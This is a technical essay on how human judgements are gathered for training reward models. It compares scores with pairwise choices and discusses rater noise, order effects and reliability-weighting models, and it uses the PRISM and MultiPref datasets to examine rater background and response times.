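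Raters interpret a scoring scale differently, which causes errors when a developer compares one rater's scores with another's, as when training a reward model on scores from many people. Having the same rater score every answer to a prompt removes this problem. Comparisons also remove it, but only because one person judges both items.

The cancellation is less complete with real raters, because their scales differ by more than a constant shift. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to score paintings from 1 to 5, after studying reference paintings for each score that they could look at again at any time. Each specialist's average score still fell anywhere from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. A specialist who gives mostly 1s and 5s will often give two paintings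 a 5 even if one is better.

Raters also change their scores over time. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had workers score how positive or negative 180 words and phrases sound, then score them again a few minutes to a few days later. The workers changed their score in 37% of cases, by an average of 1.27 points on a nine-point scale, and did so more often after longer gaps. Two scores that one rater gives on different days may therefore be partly like scores from two different raters.

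### Scores on scales that nobody knows

Subtracting each rater's average score can correct for leniency, but it needs many scores per rater. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, who tried to normalise reviewers' scores as program chair of a machine learning conference in 2012 and "generally found it significantly harmful".

Wang and Shah prove that a rater's scores can be useful beyond their order, even if nobody knows how raters use the scale. Many researchers conclude otherwise. The proof lets each rater use any scale, provided that the rater gives better items higher scores.

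Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better of two papers 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.4 and 0.2. Each reviews one paper, chosen at random. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it leads by 0.7 (0.9 to 0.2). If the lenient reviewer gets the worse paper, the worse paper leads by 0.3 (0.7 to 0.4). Always picking the paper with the higher score is therefore right half the time, but the lead is larger when that pick is right. For any two scales, whenever one assignment puts the worse paper ahead, the other puts the better paper ahead by a larger margin.

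Wang and Shah therefore pick the higher-scoring paper with a probability that increases with the gap between the two scores. One version of their rule is right about 55% of the time in this example, and it is certain to be right more often than a coin toss whatever scales the reviewers use.

This gain is small, and the setting doesn't test scores against comparisons, because each reviewer read only one paper. A reviewer who read both papers would always order them correctly, since this version of the model has no noise. The proof is a good reason for developers to keep scores they already have, but a weaker reason to ask for scores instead of comparisons. Wang and Shah themselves note that workers on quick online tasks often find ranking easier and faster.

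### When comparing beats scoring

If one rater judges both items, comparing them directly is better than scoring them only if the comparison itself is less noisy. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of such comparisons in 1927. A rater perceives the difference in quality between A and B with some normally distributed error, and picks A if the perceived difference is positive:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{q_A - q_B}{\sigma}\right)$$

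Here q is an item's quality and σ is the standard deviation of the error. The formula gives nearly the same predictions as the Bradley-Terry model, which uses a slightly different curve. In the example with a true difference of 1, a comparison with σ = 1.41 is right 76% of the time, the same rate as two scores from one rater. It is right 84% of the time with σ = 1 and 69% with σ = 2.

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether scores or comparisons are noisier in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. In each experiment, 100 people answered the same set of questions and were randomly assigned to either type a number for each item or pick the larger of two. The researchers checked whether the typed numbers put consecutive items in the right order. Because both numbers came from the same person, that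 person's overall leniency cancelled out.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between US cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
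| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Comparing was faster than scoring and had fewer errors in every task. People correctly picked which pair of cities was further apart 83% of the time, but the distances they typed gave the right order only 54% of the time. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare by silently scoring each item first. Someone may know that New York is closer to Boston than to Los Angeles without having any idea of the mileage.

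Chatbot answers are more like the search results and the taglines, where comparing had an advantage of only five points and two points, respectively. Neither task has a correct answer, so their "errors" are the rates at which people disagreed with one another.

A comparison also conveys less than a number. Shah and colleagues studied this trade-off mathematically, for n judgements spread evenly over d items. If σ_c is the noise in a score, the average squared error in the estimated qualities is dσ_c²/n. For comparisons with noise σ_o, the error lies within these limits:

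$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n} \;\le\; \text{error} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

κ is at most 0.25 and shrinks as the range of qualities grows relative to the noise. Both formats' errors are inversely proportional to n, so the better choice depends on how noisy each format is, not on how many judgements the developer collects. But the theorem doesn't locate the threshold, because the upper limit is at least 400,000 times the lower one.

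Under Thurstone's model, comparing two equally good items provides 64% as much information about the difference in their quality as a direct measurement with the same noise would. If the items differ by twice the standard deviation of the noise, this falls to 13%, because the rater will nearly always pick the better one and the choice provides little information about the size of the gap. Comparisons are therefore most useful between items of similar quality.

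Shah and colleagues also pooled the answers of five people at a time in three tasks. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better than scores did in all three. They recovered the sizes of the differences much better for city distances, somewhat better for piano notes, and about as well for spelling mistakes. Shah and colleagues advise collecting a few judgements of each kind on items with known answers, and choosing a format once the noise in each is clear.

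### Experts who did both

Zhao and colleagues provide a closer test, because the same specialists used both formats. For each of three categories, five specialists scored 50 paintings on qualities such as composition and colour, rested for two days, and then compared 612 pairs of those paintings. The researchers converted each specialist's scores into choices on the same pairs, which removed the effect of some specialists scoring more leniently than others. Agreement among the specialists was 0.306 with converted scores and 0.373 with direct comparisons, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

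Comparing was therefore somewhat more consistent than scoring, even without leniency. Some of the gap may come from the five-point scale, which turns small differences between paintings into ties. The specialists had also seen every painting before they started comparing.

Comparing took 108 hours of the specialists' time and scoring took 7. The researchers report that a ranking based on one specialist's comparisons had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from all five specialists' comparisons. A ranking based on three specialists' scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all five specialists' scores. At the average speed, three specialists needed about 84 minutes to score the paintings, while one specialist needed over seven hours to compare them. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable because each is measured against a different full ranking, but a developer who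 pays by the hour might well get a better ranking from scores.

### Whether fewer options mean fewer errors

Raters with fewer options will agree more often, even if they judge no better. In Zhao and colleagues' study, all five specialists gave the same score in only 5.7% of cases but made the same choice in 42.4% of pairs. When the researchers converted the original scores into choices, unanimity rose to 28.7%, so most of the difference came from how they counted agreement.

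Kiritchenko and Mohammad's experiment also suggests that the number of options isn't what matters. They collected judgements of 3,207 English words and short phrases in two formats. In one, workers scored each term from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). In the other, called best-worst scaling, workers saw four terms and picked the most positive and the most negative. These two picks determine five of the six comparisons between the four terms. A term's final value is the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative.

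To measure reliability, the researchers split the judgements into random halves, ranked the terms using each half, and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for scores. Best-worst scaling needed 30% as many judgements as scoring to reach 0.95. The difference was largest for tricky phrases. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with scores.

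A worker who picks the best and worst of four terms has 12 possible answers (four choices for the best, then three for the worst), compared with nine on the rating scale. Even so, best-worst scaling was more reliable, so the gain more likely comes from seeing other terms alongside each one and from avoiding differences in how workers interpret the scale.

The 70% saving is in the number of judgements, not time. Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted judging a set of four terms as one judgement, equal to one score, and didn't measure how much effort each took. If judging a set of four takes more than about three times as long as giving a single score, scoring is faster overall. Four chatbot answers also take far longer to read than four words.

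Smaller or less direct tests give mixed results. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a survey of five raters in which judging the beauty of abstract art took 14 seconds by comparison and 25 seconds by score. Some raters agreed with the others more when they compared, and some when they scored. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, cite several earlier studies in which people's comparisons of texts were more reliable than their direct ratings.

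### Small differences between answers with equal scores

Comparisons may also pick up differences that are too small for a scoring scale. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested this on chatbot answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five raters first scored two answers to the same prompt from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, then said which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The form had no option for a tie, although raters could mark both answers as invalid. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

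Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparing separates answers more finely. But their way of combining raters can turn guesses into a preference. They kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and averaged them. Suppose all the raters see no difference and each toss a coin to decide which answer to mark as "slightly better". The method records a preference whenever at least three raters agree, which happens 25% of the time with three raters, 62.5% with four and always with five. Some of the 45.5% must reflect real differences, but guessing alone could produce a figure that high.

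The same filtering explains the high agreement in the published dataset. On a scale where 1 is perfect, raters' agreement on the original comparisons was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 once the researchers kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely. It reached 0.878 after they also dropped pairs with no overall preference. In all, they removed about 30% of the pairs. The remaining pairs may be good training data, but 0.878 doesn't measure how well people agree when they compare answers.

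Song and colleagues found the opposite pattern when raters could declare a tie. Translators who only chose between translations called 16% to 19% of pairs equal, while scores based on marked errors tied in about 7%. The researchers think marking errors helps translators notice fine distinctions but also creates some spurious ones.

### Order effects and circular choices

Comparisons also have errors of their own, as raters may favour whichever answer comes first or last. In Wang and colleagues' data, the second answer won 41.6% of comparisons and the first won 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 percentage points. The raters may have preferred what they read last, or better models may have written more of the second answers. The gap in helpfulness scores is almost the same, with the second answer scoring higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. If order caused the gap in comparisons, it affected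 scores too, which is possible because the raters scored both answers together.

Every specialist in Zhao and colleagues' study chose the painting labelled A more than half the time, with rates from 53% to 70%. The specialists may have preferred one side of the screen, or the rates may reflect how the researchers arranged the pairs. A developer can deal with order effects by showing each pair in a random order and recording that order.

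Raters can also contradict themselves by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They may do this by mistake or because they use a different standard for each pair. For example, a rater may prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its style, and C to A for its brevity. Scores can't form a cycle like this because numbers have an order, so a rater's shifts between standards can't be detected this way in scores.

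Circular choices were rare among the painting specialists, at 0.10% to 4.47% of each specialist's sets of three paintings. Tossing a coin for every pair would give 25% on average. But the specialists judged one named quality at a time, which leaves less room to change standards than deciding which of two chatbot answers is better overall.

### Low uncertainty and known uncertainty

Even if comparisons were always less noisy than scores, they would be more precise but not more definite. Definiteness means knowing the uncertainty, and a single forced choice hides the rater's doubt as much as a single score does.

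A defender of the claim can reply that developers don't rely on single choices, because they can repeat a comparison and see how often the answer changes. This works, but it takes many repetitions. If seven out of ten raters choose A, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Asking different people also measures how much they disagree with each other, which may have little to do with how unsure any of them was.

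Estimating uncertainty with a noise model takes less work. If a developer fits Thurstone's or Bradley and Terry's formula to many overlapping pairs, it gives a probability for every pair, including those that only one rater has judged. Zhao and colleagues' data suit this method well because each painting appeared in about 24 pairs, and any two paintings had either been compared directly or both been compared with the same third painting.

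A developer can also estimate how noisy a rater is, without asking the same question twice, from how often the rater's choices are circular. If three items are evenly spaced in quality and the noise is as large as the gap between neighbours, Thurstone's model predicts a circle in about 4% of such sets. If the noise is half as large, the prediction falls to 0.05%.

This reply works for large sets of comparisons if the noise is the same for every pair. That assumption fails when a rater can easily see a trivial spelling mistake but is unsure about a dangerous dose. The estimate is also only relative, because choices alone can't separate the size of the noise from the size of the differences in quality. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem in their proofs by assuming that they know the size of the noise. Repeated scores show the noise directly in points on the scale, as with the workers who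 changed their scores by 1.27 points. But the relative estimate is enough to predict choices, which is all many developers need.

The bigger problem with the reply is that the same remedies apply to scores. Developers can collect repeated scores and fit a noise model that accounts for leniency. Repetition and modelling make a whole dataset more definite in either format, so they aren't evidence that comparisons are more definite than scores.

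Licht and colleagues showed with language models how much a record of uncertainty can add to scores. They asked the models to rate political texts on a scale from 1 to 9, for example on how negative a campaign advert was. The models bunched their answers on a few numbers, and one gave most adverts either a 1 or an 8. Comparisons by the same models produced better measurements than these scores. But a language model also assigns a probability to each possible score before it answers. When the researchers averaged all nine scores, weighted by those probabilities, the results were as good as those from comparisons or better. People can't report nine probabilities so easily, but the result is consistent with the framework, in which scores with a measure of confidence belong beside comparisons.

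### When scores and comparisons disagree

If both formats measured the same judgement, they should usually favour the same answer. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found that they often don't. Thirteen online workers scored chatbot answers from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the same answers in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers combined three workers' judgements for each item and checked whether the two formats gave the same result on 500 pairs:

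| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores: equal** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Scores: first better** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Scores: second better** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The formats disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs, compared with about 67% expected by chance, given how often each result occurred. The paper's introduction gives the disagreement rate for people as 58%, but its tables give that figure for GPT-3.5, which did the same task.

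Ties account for most of the disagreement between the two formats. In 45% of all pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The formats gave opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. When both gave a winner, they agreed about two thirds of the time.

Workers also disagreed when they used the same format. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth worker's comparisons against the majority of the other three and found 62.7% agreement, with half credit where only one side said "equal". By the same measure, the agreement between scores and comparisons is 63.1% (40.6% plus half of 45%). The two formats matched each other about as well as one worker matched the majority of three others using the same format. Random answers with the same share of ties would get about 56%.

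Noise and differences between people could explain most of the disagreement, but the format may still matter. The 63.1% agreement is between two combined judgements, which should be steadier than one worker's, so it would probably be higher if the formats were equivalent.

A further test by Bansal and colleagues supports this reading. They had people score both answers side by side and compared the resulting order with the one from separate scores. The two orders disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs, although both came from scores. The researchers think people attend to different qualities when they see two answers together. Their examples conflict, though. According to the abstract, workers favoured dense answers when scoring and accurate ones when comparing, but in a case the paper discusses in detail, those who compared preferred the denser answer and those who scored marked it down.

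Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on comparisons from GPT-3.5. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers by a small language model, and people judged the picks against answers from a stronger model. When people judged by comparing, the small model's win rate rose by 11.2 points with the reward model trained on comparisons and by 5.3 points with the one trained on scores. When people judged by scoring, the reward model trained on scores did better, with a gain of about 5 points compared with about 4 for the other.

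The researchers conclude that each format favours models trained with it, but the evidence is lopsided. The second test used 553 prompts, so a difference of one point is well within its margin of error. On these figures, training on comparisons was clearly better by one standard and about equal by the other.

Wang and colleagues' results don't fit the pattern either. They trained reward models on scores and on comparisons of the same answers, then tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark made up of comparisons. The model trained on helpfulness scores got 93.0% right and the one trained on plain comparisons got 91.5%, so training in the test's format gave no advantage. A model trained first on scores and then on comparisons, with strong preferences counting for more, got 93.7%.

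In simulations, Fageot and colleagues found a similar benefit from mixing the formats. With a fixed budget, scores and comparisons together could do better than either alone when the order of the best items mattered most. The budget can stretch to scoring every item, but the best items tend to get similar scores near the top of the scale, and comparisons can separate them.

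## Expertise, background, task familiarity and response time

The third proposal by Metz, Lindner and colleagues is to measure characteristics of the rater and the session as well as the answer. For example, if eight raters choose the wrong dose of a child's medicine and two pharmacists choose the right one, a developer can't tell from scores or comparisons which two to believe, but could if each rater's profession were recorded.

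The same kind of note can do harm elsewhere. Suppose ten raters compare two jokes, and the two who prefer the second joke are the only ones over 60. A developer who gives them less weight corrects no error, and the model learns less about what older people find funny. Before using a measure, a developer therefore has to decide whether it is evidence of how often a rater is wrong or of what the rater values:

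| Measure | How developers collect it | Evidence of errors | Evidence of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Degrees, licences and work history, usually at recruitment | Fairly good within the subject | Weak, though people in one profession may share tastes |
| Self-rated expertise or familiarity | A question on the form | Indirect, because people misjudge themselves | Weak |
| Test items | Items with known answers among the ordinary ones | The most direct | None for facts; for matters of taste, they measure agreement with whoever wrote the answers |
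| Background, such as age or religion | A survey | Usually none | Its main use |
| Response time | Time stamps in the software's logs | Ambiguous | Perhaps a sign of how strong a preference is |

Many developers use credentials to decide who may rate. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset with three to five raters per item, required a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for questions in other languages. Everyone who met the requirement could rate.

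### Three roles for a rater

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the philosopher Steve Coyne argues that the right way to recruit and check raters, and to combine their judgments, depends on why the developer should listen to them. Coyne describes three possible roles for raters.

In the extension model, raters stand in for developers who don't have time to judge every answer. A good rater judges as the developer would, so developers can compare raters' judgments with their own and drop raters who differ too much. OpenAI's researchers did roughly this for InstructGPT, a 2022 language model. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

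In the evidence model, raters know something the developer doesn't. If the developer wants to learn a fact, such as the right dose, they should look for raters with expertise and can treat agreement among them as a good sign. If the developer wants to learn what a community thinks, such as whether a word is offensive, the raters should resemble that community. In that case agreement doesn't indicate quality, and the developer should record a 70–30 split as it is, because they wanted to learn how opinion divides.

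In the authority model, raters settle a question because of who they are, somewhat like a jury. They need to be a random or representative group, and the developer has to accept their verdict even when it seems wrong. Testing them against the developer's answers would remove the independence that gives their verdict its authority.

Giving error-prone raters less weight therefore makes sense when raters stand in for the developer or supply evidence about facts. In other cases, it discounts the views the developer set out to collect. Coyne calls it self-defeating to recruit raters to represent a community and then remove those who disagree with the developers.

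Coyne recommends dividing the rating task into parts and treating each differently. The accuracy of a dose should be judged by evidence, while developers can mostly choose a chatbot's tone. Coyne assigns the question of whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer to authority, even though there is a fact about who won. Someone who thinks that fact settles the question would assign it to evidence, so developers will also disagree about which questions belong in which part. Coyne leaves open how much each part should count in the final reward.

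Background can sometimes be a form of expertise. Coyne cites the argument that people in a particular situation can often foresee harms that outsiders miss. A developer who asks raters whether a phrase is a slur in some dialect should give more weight to answers from people who speak it, for the same reason that pharmacists' answers deserve more weight on questions about drug doses.

### Reliability as a multiplier

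Once a developer has decided that differences between raters are errors, the simplest way to use them is to give each rater a reliability parameter, the β that multiplies the difference in value in the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ chooses A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_k (r(A) - r(B))}}$$

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats β as the rater's ability. Suppose Elena's β is 1.5 and Farid's is 0.5. If A is better than B by 1, Elena chooses A 82% of the time and Farid 62%. If A is better by 4, Elena chooses it 99.8% of the time and Farid 88%.

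Suppose Elena and Farid are the only raters for a new pair, and Elena chooses A while Farid chooses B. The ordinary formula treats this as a tie, with a fitted difference of zero. When the formula uses each rater's own β value, the difference that makes these two answers most probable is about 0.9 in favour of A. Elena's choice counts for more, but Farid's still reduces the difference.

Developers usually have to estimate β from the same choices they use to estimate the values. Raters whose choices fit the values estimated from everyone's choices get a high β, which gives their choices more influence on those values. The choices do not determine the scale of β or the values, because doubling every β and halving every value gives the same predictions. Developers can fix the scale by, for example, setting the average β to 1.

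*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) discusses models that allow a negative β for a rater who consistently prefers what the others reject. If that rater misread the scale or is trying to sabotage the data, reversing their answers recovers useful information. But a rater with the opposite taste would also get a negative β, and reversing their answers would train the model to do what they dislike. Flipping the sign of every β and every value leaves the predictions unchanged, so the choices alone can't show which group of raters should have a positive β, and in practice someone has to assume that most raters are right.

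Estimates for raters with only a few answers depend heavily on luck. A common remedy is to pull each rater's estimate towards the average, more strongly when the rater has given fewer answers. *PEBS* (2026) applies this idea to reward models, with a separate multiplier and offset for each rater. It also argues for modelling raters separately because a reward model trained on pooled answers fits an average rater who may match no real person.

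### Dawid and Skene's error rates

A multiplier assumes raters make most of their mistakes on close calls. Someone who clicks without reading on a fifth of the items will be wrong just as often on easy items as on hard ones. The Dawid-Skene model handles such raters better because it gives each rater fixed error rates for each possible true answer.

Suppose half of all chatbot answers are harmful, and Gita flags 95% of the harmful ones but also 30% of the harmless ones. An answer she flags then has a 76% chance of being harmful, and one she passes has about a 7% chance. Her overall accuracy of 82.5% doesn't show that her passes are much more trustworthy than her flags.

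The method estimates each rater's error rates without needing the true answers in advance. It starts with a guess at those answers, such as the majority's choice, and estimates the error rates from that guess. It then uses the error rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply this idea to language models. Each rater has one reliability, η, which is the probability that the rater's choice matches the true preference. The language model under training takes the place of the majority. If it currently gives a probability p that the answer the rater chose is truly better, the probability that the rater's choice is correct is:

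$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Suppose the model gives A an 80% chance of being better, but a rater chose B, so p is 20%. If the rater's reliability is 90%, the choice has a 69% chance of being correct. If it is 60%, the chance is only 27%, and training pushes the model mostly towards A, which the rater rejected. The rater's new reliability is the average of w, the chance that a choice is correct, over all their answers.

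This works well for slips and random clicks, but it can also reverse the pharmacists' answers. Suppose the model has learned from the other raters that the wrong dose has a 95% chance of being better. The formula then gives even a pharmacist with 90% reliability only a 32% chance of being correct. One such item hardly changes the pharmacist's estimated reliability, but a specialist who mostly judges such items would get a low estimate. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to trust wrong labels. They also assume that every pair has one true preference, so the method treats disagreement on matters of taste as error.

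They tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons from 227 raters, each with an identifier. They measured results with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares the trained model's answers with a reference. Compared with ordinary DPO, the method raised the win rate from 39.3% to 44.4% for a Llama 3 model and from 26.4% to 28.8% for a Mistral model.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from knowing who gave each answer. On other data that didn't identify raters, Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as if one rater had given them, and the win rates still rose by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Discounting suspicious answers may therefore help about as much when raters aren't identified.

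### Separating a rater's severity from an item's difficulty

Some raters make few random errors but set a higher bar than others. The Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, estimates this bar separately from the difficulty of the question. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a version for judging how hateful social media comments are. It gives the odds that a rater picks one response option over the next milder one:

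$$\log(\text{odds}) = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau$$

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the rater's severity and τ is the height of that step on the response scale. In this model, a severe rater has a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful and so flags fewer comments.

Suppose a comment has a θ of 1, and ignore τ. Hana's severity is −1 and Igor's is 1. For a question with a difficulty of 0, such as whether the comment is insulting, Hana says yes 88% of the time and Igor 50%. For a question with a difficulty of 2, such as whether it calls for violence, Hana says yes 50% of the time and Igor 12%. If Hana answered only the first question and Igor only the second, their raw answers would give very different impressions of the comment. The model can recover the same θ from both if enough raters, questions and comments overlap.

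This resembles the correction for lenient scorers, with the question's difficulty as an extra term.

Sachdeva and Boudol used 50,070 comments that 11,143 people had judged on ten questions ranging from respect to genocide. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from people's answers, then placed nine language models on the same scale. All nine had a lower threshold for flagging comments than the median person.

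Their results also show why agreement is an incomplete check on raters. On the question about violence, the language models agreed well with one another (0.758, where 1 is perfect), but the steps between the five response options were out of order, so a higher option didn't reliably require a more hateful comment. Reversing the order of the questions made four models significantly more severe. For one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful option fell by almost half.

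A single severity number can also be too simple. Sachdeva and Boudol let each model's severity vary with the group a comment was about, and severity differed significantly from the model's usual level in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted.

Human raters vary in this way too. Sachdeva and Boudol cite earlier research in which raters judged comments differently when the comments targeted their own group. The formula can measure such a difference, but it can't determine whether to remove it. A high threshold for counting something as a mistake in medical advice is a fault to correct, but a low threshold for calling a comment hateful may come from having been the target of such comments.

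### Experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref

MultiPref, which Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, could help researchers see what expertise adds. Kaufmann and colleagues describe it as 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers to 5,323 prompts. Two raters with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair. They said which answer was better overall and whether the preference was clear or slight, judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and explained their choices. The software recorded how long they took.

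Accounts of the dataset differ on the number of raters. Kaufmann and colleagues and Cao and colleagues report 227, while *Diverging Preferences* reports 189. It also reports that the raters were recruited through the crowdwork site Prolific and that their level of education determined who counted as an expert.

Research using MultiPref has mostly used it for its rater identities and strength labels, so it reveals little about the gap between experts and crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues drew one of the four judgements at random for each comparison, which mixes the two groups. Cao and colleagues estimated each rater's reliability and found that most were reliable, but their method discounted the answers of a sizeable minority. Credentials would be an easy substitute for estimating reliability if crowdworkers made up most of that minority, but a poor one if experts were just as common in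 it.

Higher agreement among experts would not show that they rate more accurately. Two doctors may agree more with each other than with crowdworkers because both know the right dose, or because both like answers written in the style of a textbook. Separating these explanations requires items with known answers. There seems to be little evidence of this kind on raters of AI outputs, either for credentials or for self-rated expertise or familiarity. Self-ratings probably share some of the weaknesses of raters' stated confidence, since people who know little about a subject may not realize how little they know.

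Because MultiPref collects separate verdicts on truthfulness and helpfulness, a developer could give the experts more weight on truthfulness and count all four raters equally on helpfulness. This compromise would fit Coyne's advice. A graduate degree is still a coarse measure of expertise, because a heart specialist may know little about drug doses for children.

### What background explained in PRISM

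PRISM has much more detail about its raters. Before scoring any answers, its 1,500 participants filled in a survey on their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, work and country. They also described their values and said how familiar they were with language models. About 61% were somewhat familiar, 28% very familiar and 10% not at all familiar.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* found some connection between participants' backgrounds and what they talked about. Of the links it tested between personal characteristics and 22 conversation topics, 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older people, for example, asked more about elections and travel. But most topics attracted a wide mix of people, and participants who asked nearly the same question still differed in which answers they liked.

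The ranking of the 21 language models also depended on who was judging. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of this variation must be due to chance, because rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot.

The clearest finding is that how well a model suits a population can depend on who chooses it. The researchers let small groups of participants pick their favourite model, then measured how well it suited other people. A model chosen by US men tended to suit the US population less well than one chosen by a representative group of the same size. One hundred white Americans appeared to choose at least as well for the population as a representative hundred did, but their choice suited non-white Americans less well, a loss that was not visible in the average over the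 whole population. No model was everyone's favourite, and even the most popular one among US participants was chosen only 45% of the time when it appeared beside other models.

Kirk and colleagues then tested whether a person's background is enough to predict what that person likes. In PRISM-X, the 530 returning participants didn't know which of the four models was which:

- a generic Llama model;
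- a Llama model whose instructions included the participant's demographic details, in some cases with a summary of their past preferences;
- a model fine-tuned on the pooled ratings of all PRISM participants;
- a model fine-tuned on the same ratings, with adjustments for each participant.

After the first answer, participants chose the individually adjusted model 31.8% of the time, the one with pooled training 28.5%, the generic one 22.0% and the one with personal details in its instructions 17.7%. On a 100-point slider, they rated the individually adjusted model only about 1.5 points higher than the one with pooled training. The model with personal details in its instructions averaged 52 when those details were only demographic, and 59 when they also included a summary of past preferences.

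Describing the user therefore didn't help, but it may not have done harm. The models with user descriptions wrote the shortest answers, and their disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. The models were also small, and stronger ones might use the same details better.

In a further test, GPT-4o used each participant's demographics, stated values and wishes for AI behaviour to predict how that person would rank the four models. When it also read their conversations, it picked their favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own scores identified their favourite 68.8% of the time, so GPT-4o's improvement over guessing was about a third of the improvement from using those scores.

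A rater's background predicts little about their next choice, so it is a poor basis for adjusting individual answers. Background still matters when a developer decides whom to recruit, because small average differences between groups can change which model wins.

Between 2023 and 2025, the share of these participants who called themselves very familiar with language models rose from 25% to 49%, and daily use rose from 5% to 32%. Their general wishes for AI behaviour stayed much the same, although greater familiarity may have changed how well they spot errors. Because familiarity can change this quickly, developers who record it should also record the date.

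### Faster answers as stronger preferences

Response time is the easiest contextual measure to collect, because most software already logs when people click. Psychologists have long found that people tend to choose faster when they strongly prefer one option. One explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers impressions of two options, and each impression moves a running total towards A or B with some random error. The person answers when the total reaches the boundary for either option, which tends to happen sooner when the options differ more in value.

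*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version whose boundaries are at +½ and −½. If Δ is the difference in value, the chance of choosing the better option is the same as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the average decision time follows from standard results:

$$\text{average time} = \frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{2\Delta}$$

| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time, relative to two equal options |
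|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 29% |
| 14 | 99.9999% | 14% |

Differences of 7 and 14 produce almost the same choices, but choices at 14 take half as long. Dividing the average choice by the average response time recovers the difference, with each choice of A counted as +½ and each choice of B as −½. At a difference of 1, both averages are 0.231 in the model's units, so their ratio is 1.

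*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that a reward model given only choices can't always adapt to a new kind of rater from a few examples, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. The proof assumes the drift-diffusion model is correct. Real response times also include reading time, and some people are faster than others.

Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, needs a weaker assumption. It doesn't convert seconds into values, and assumes only that among similar comparisons, the faster answer shows the stronger preference. The software first sorts comparisons into groups with the same rater and answers of similar length. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest. Training then looks for values that make both the choices and this ranking probable. For a group of two comparisons, the probability is:

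$$P = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}$$

Here s₁ is the difference in value between the chosen and rejected answers in the faster comparison, and s₂ is the same difference in the slower one. The 1 represents having no preference, which ranks last. If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, the probability is 49%. Swapping them gives 22%, so training favours a larger difference where the rater answered faster. With one comparison in a group, the formula becomes ordinary Bradley-Terry.

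### Results on simulated and real response times

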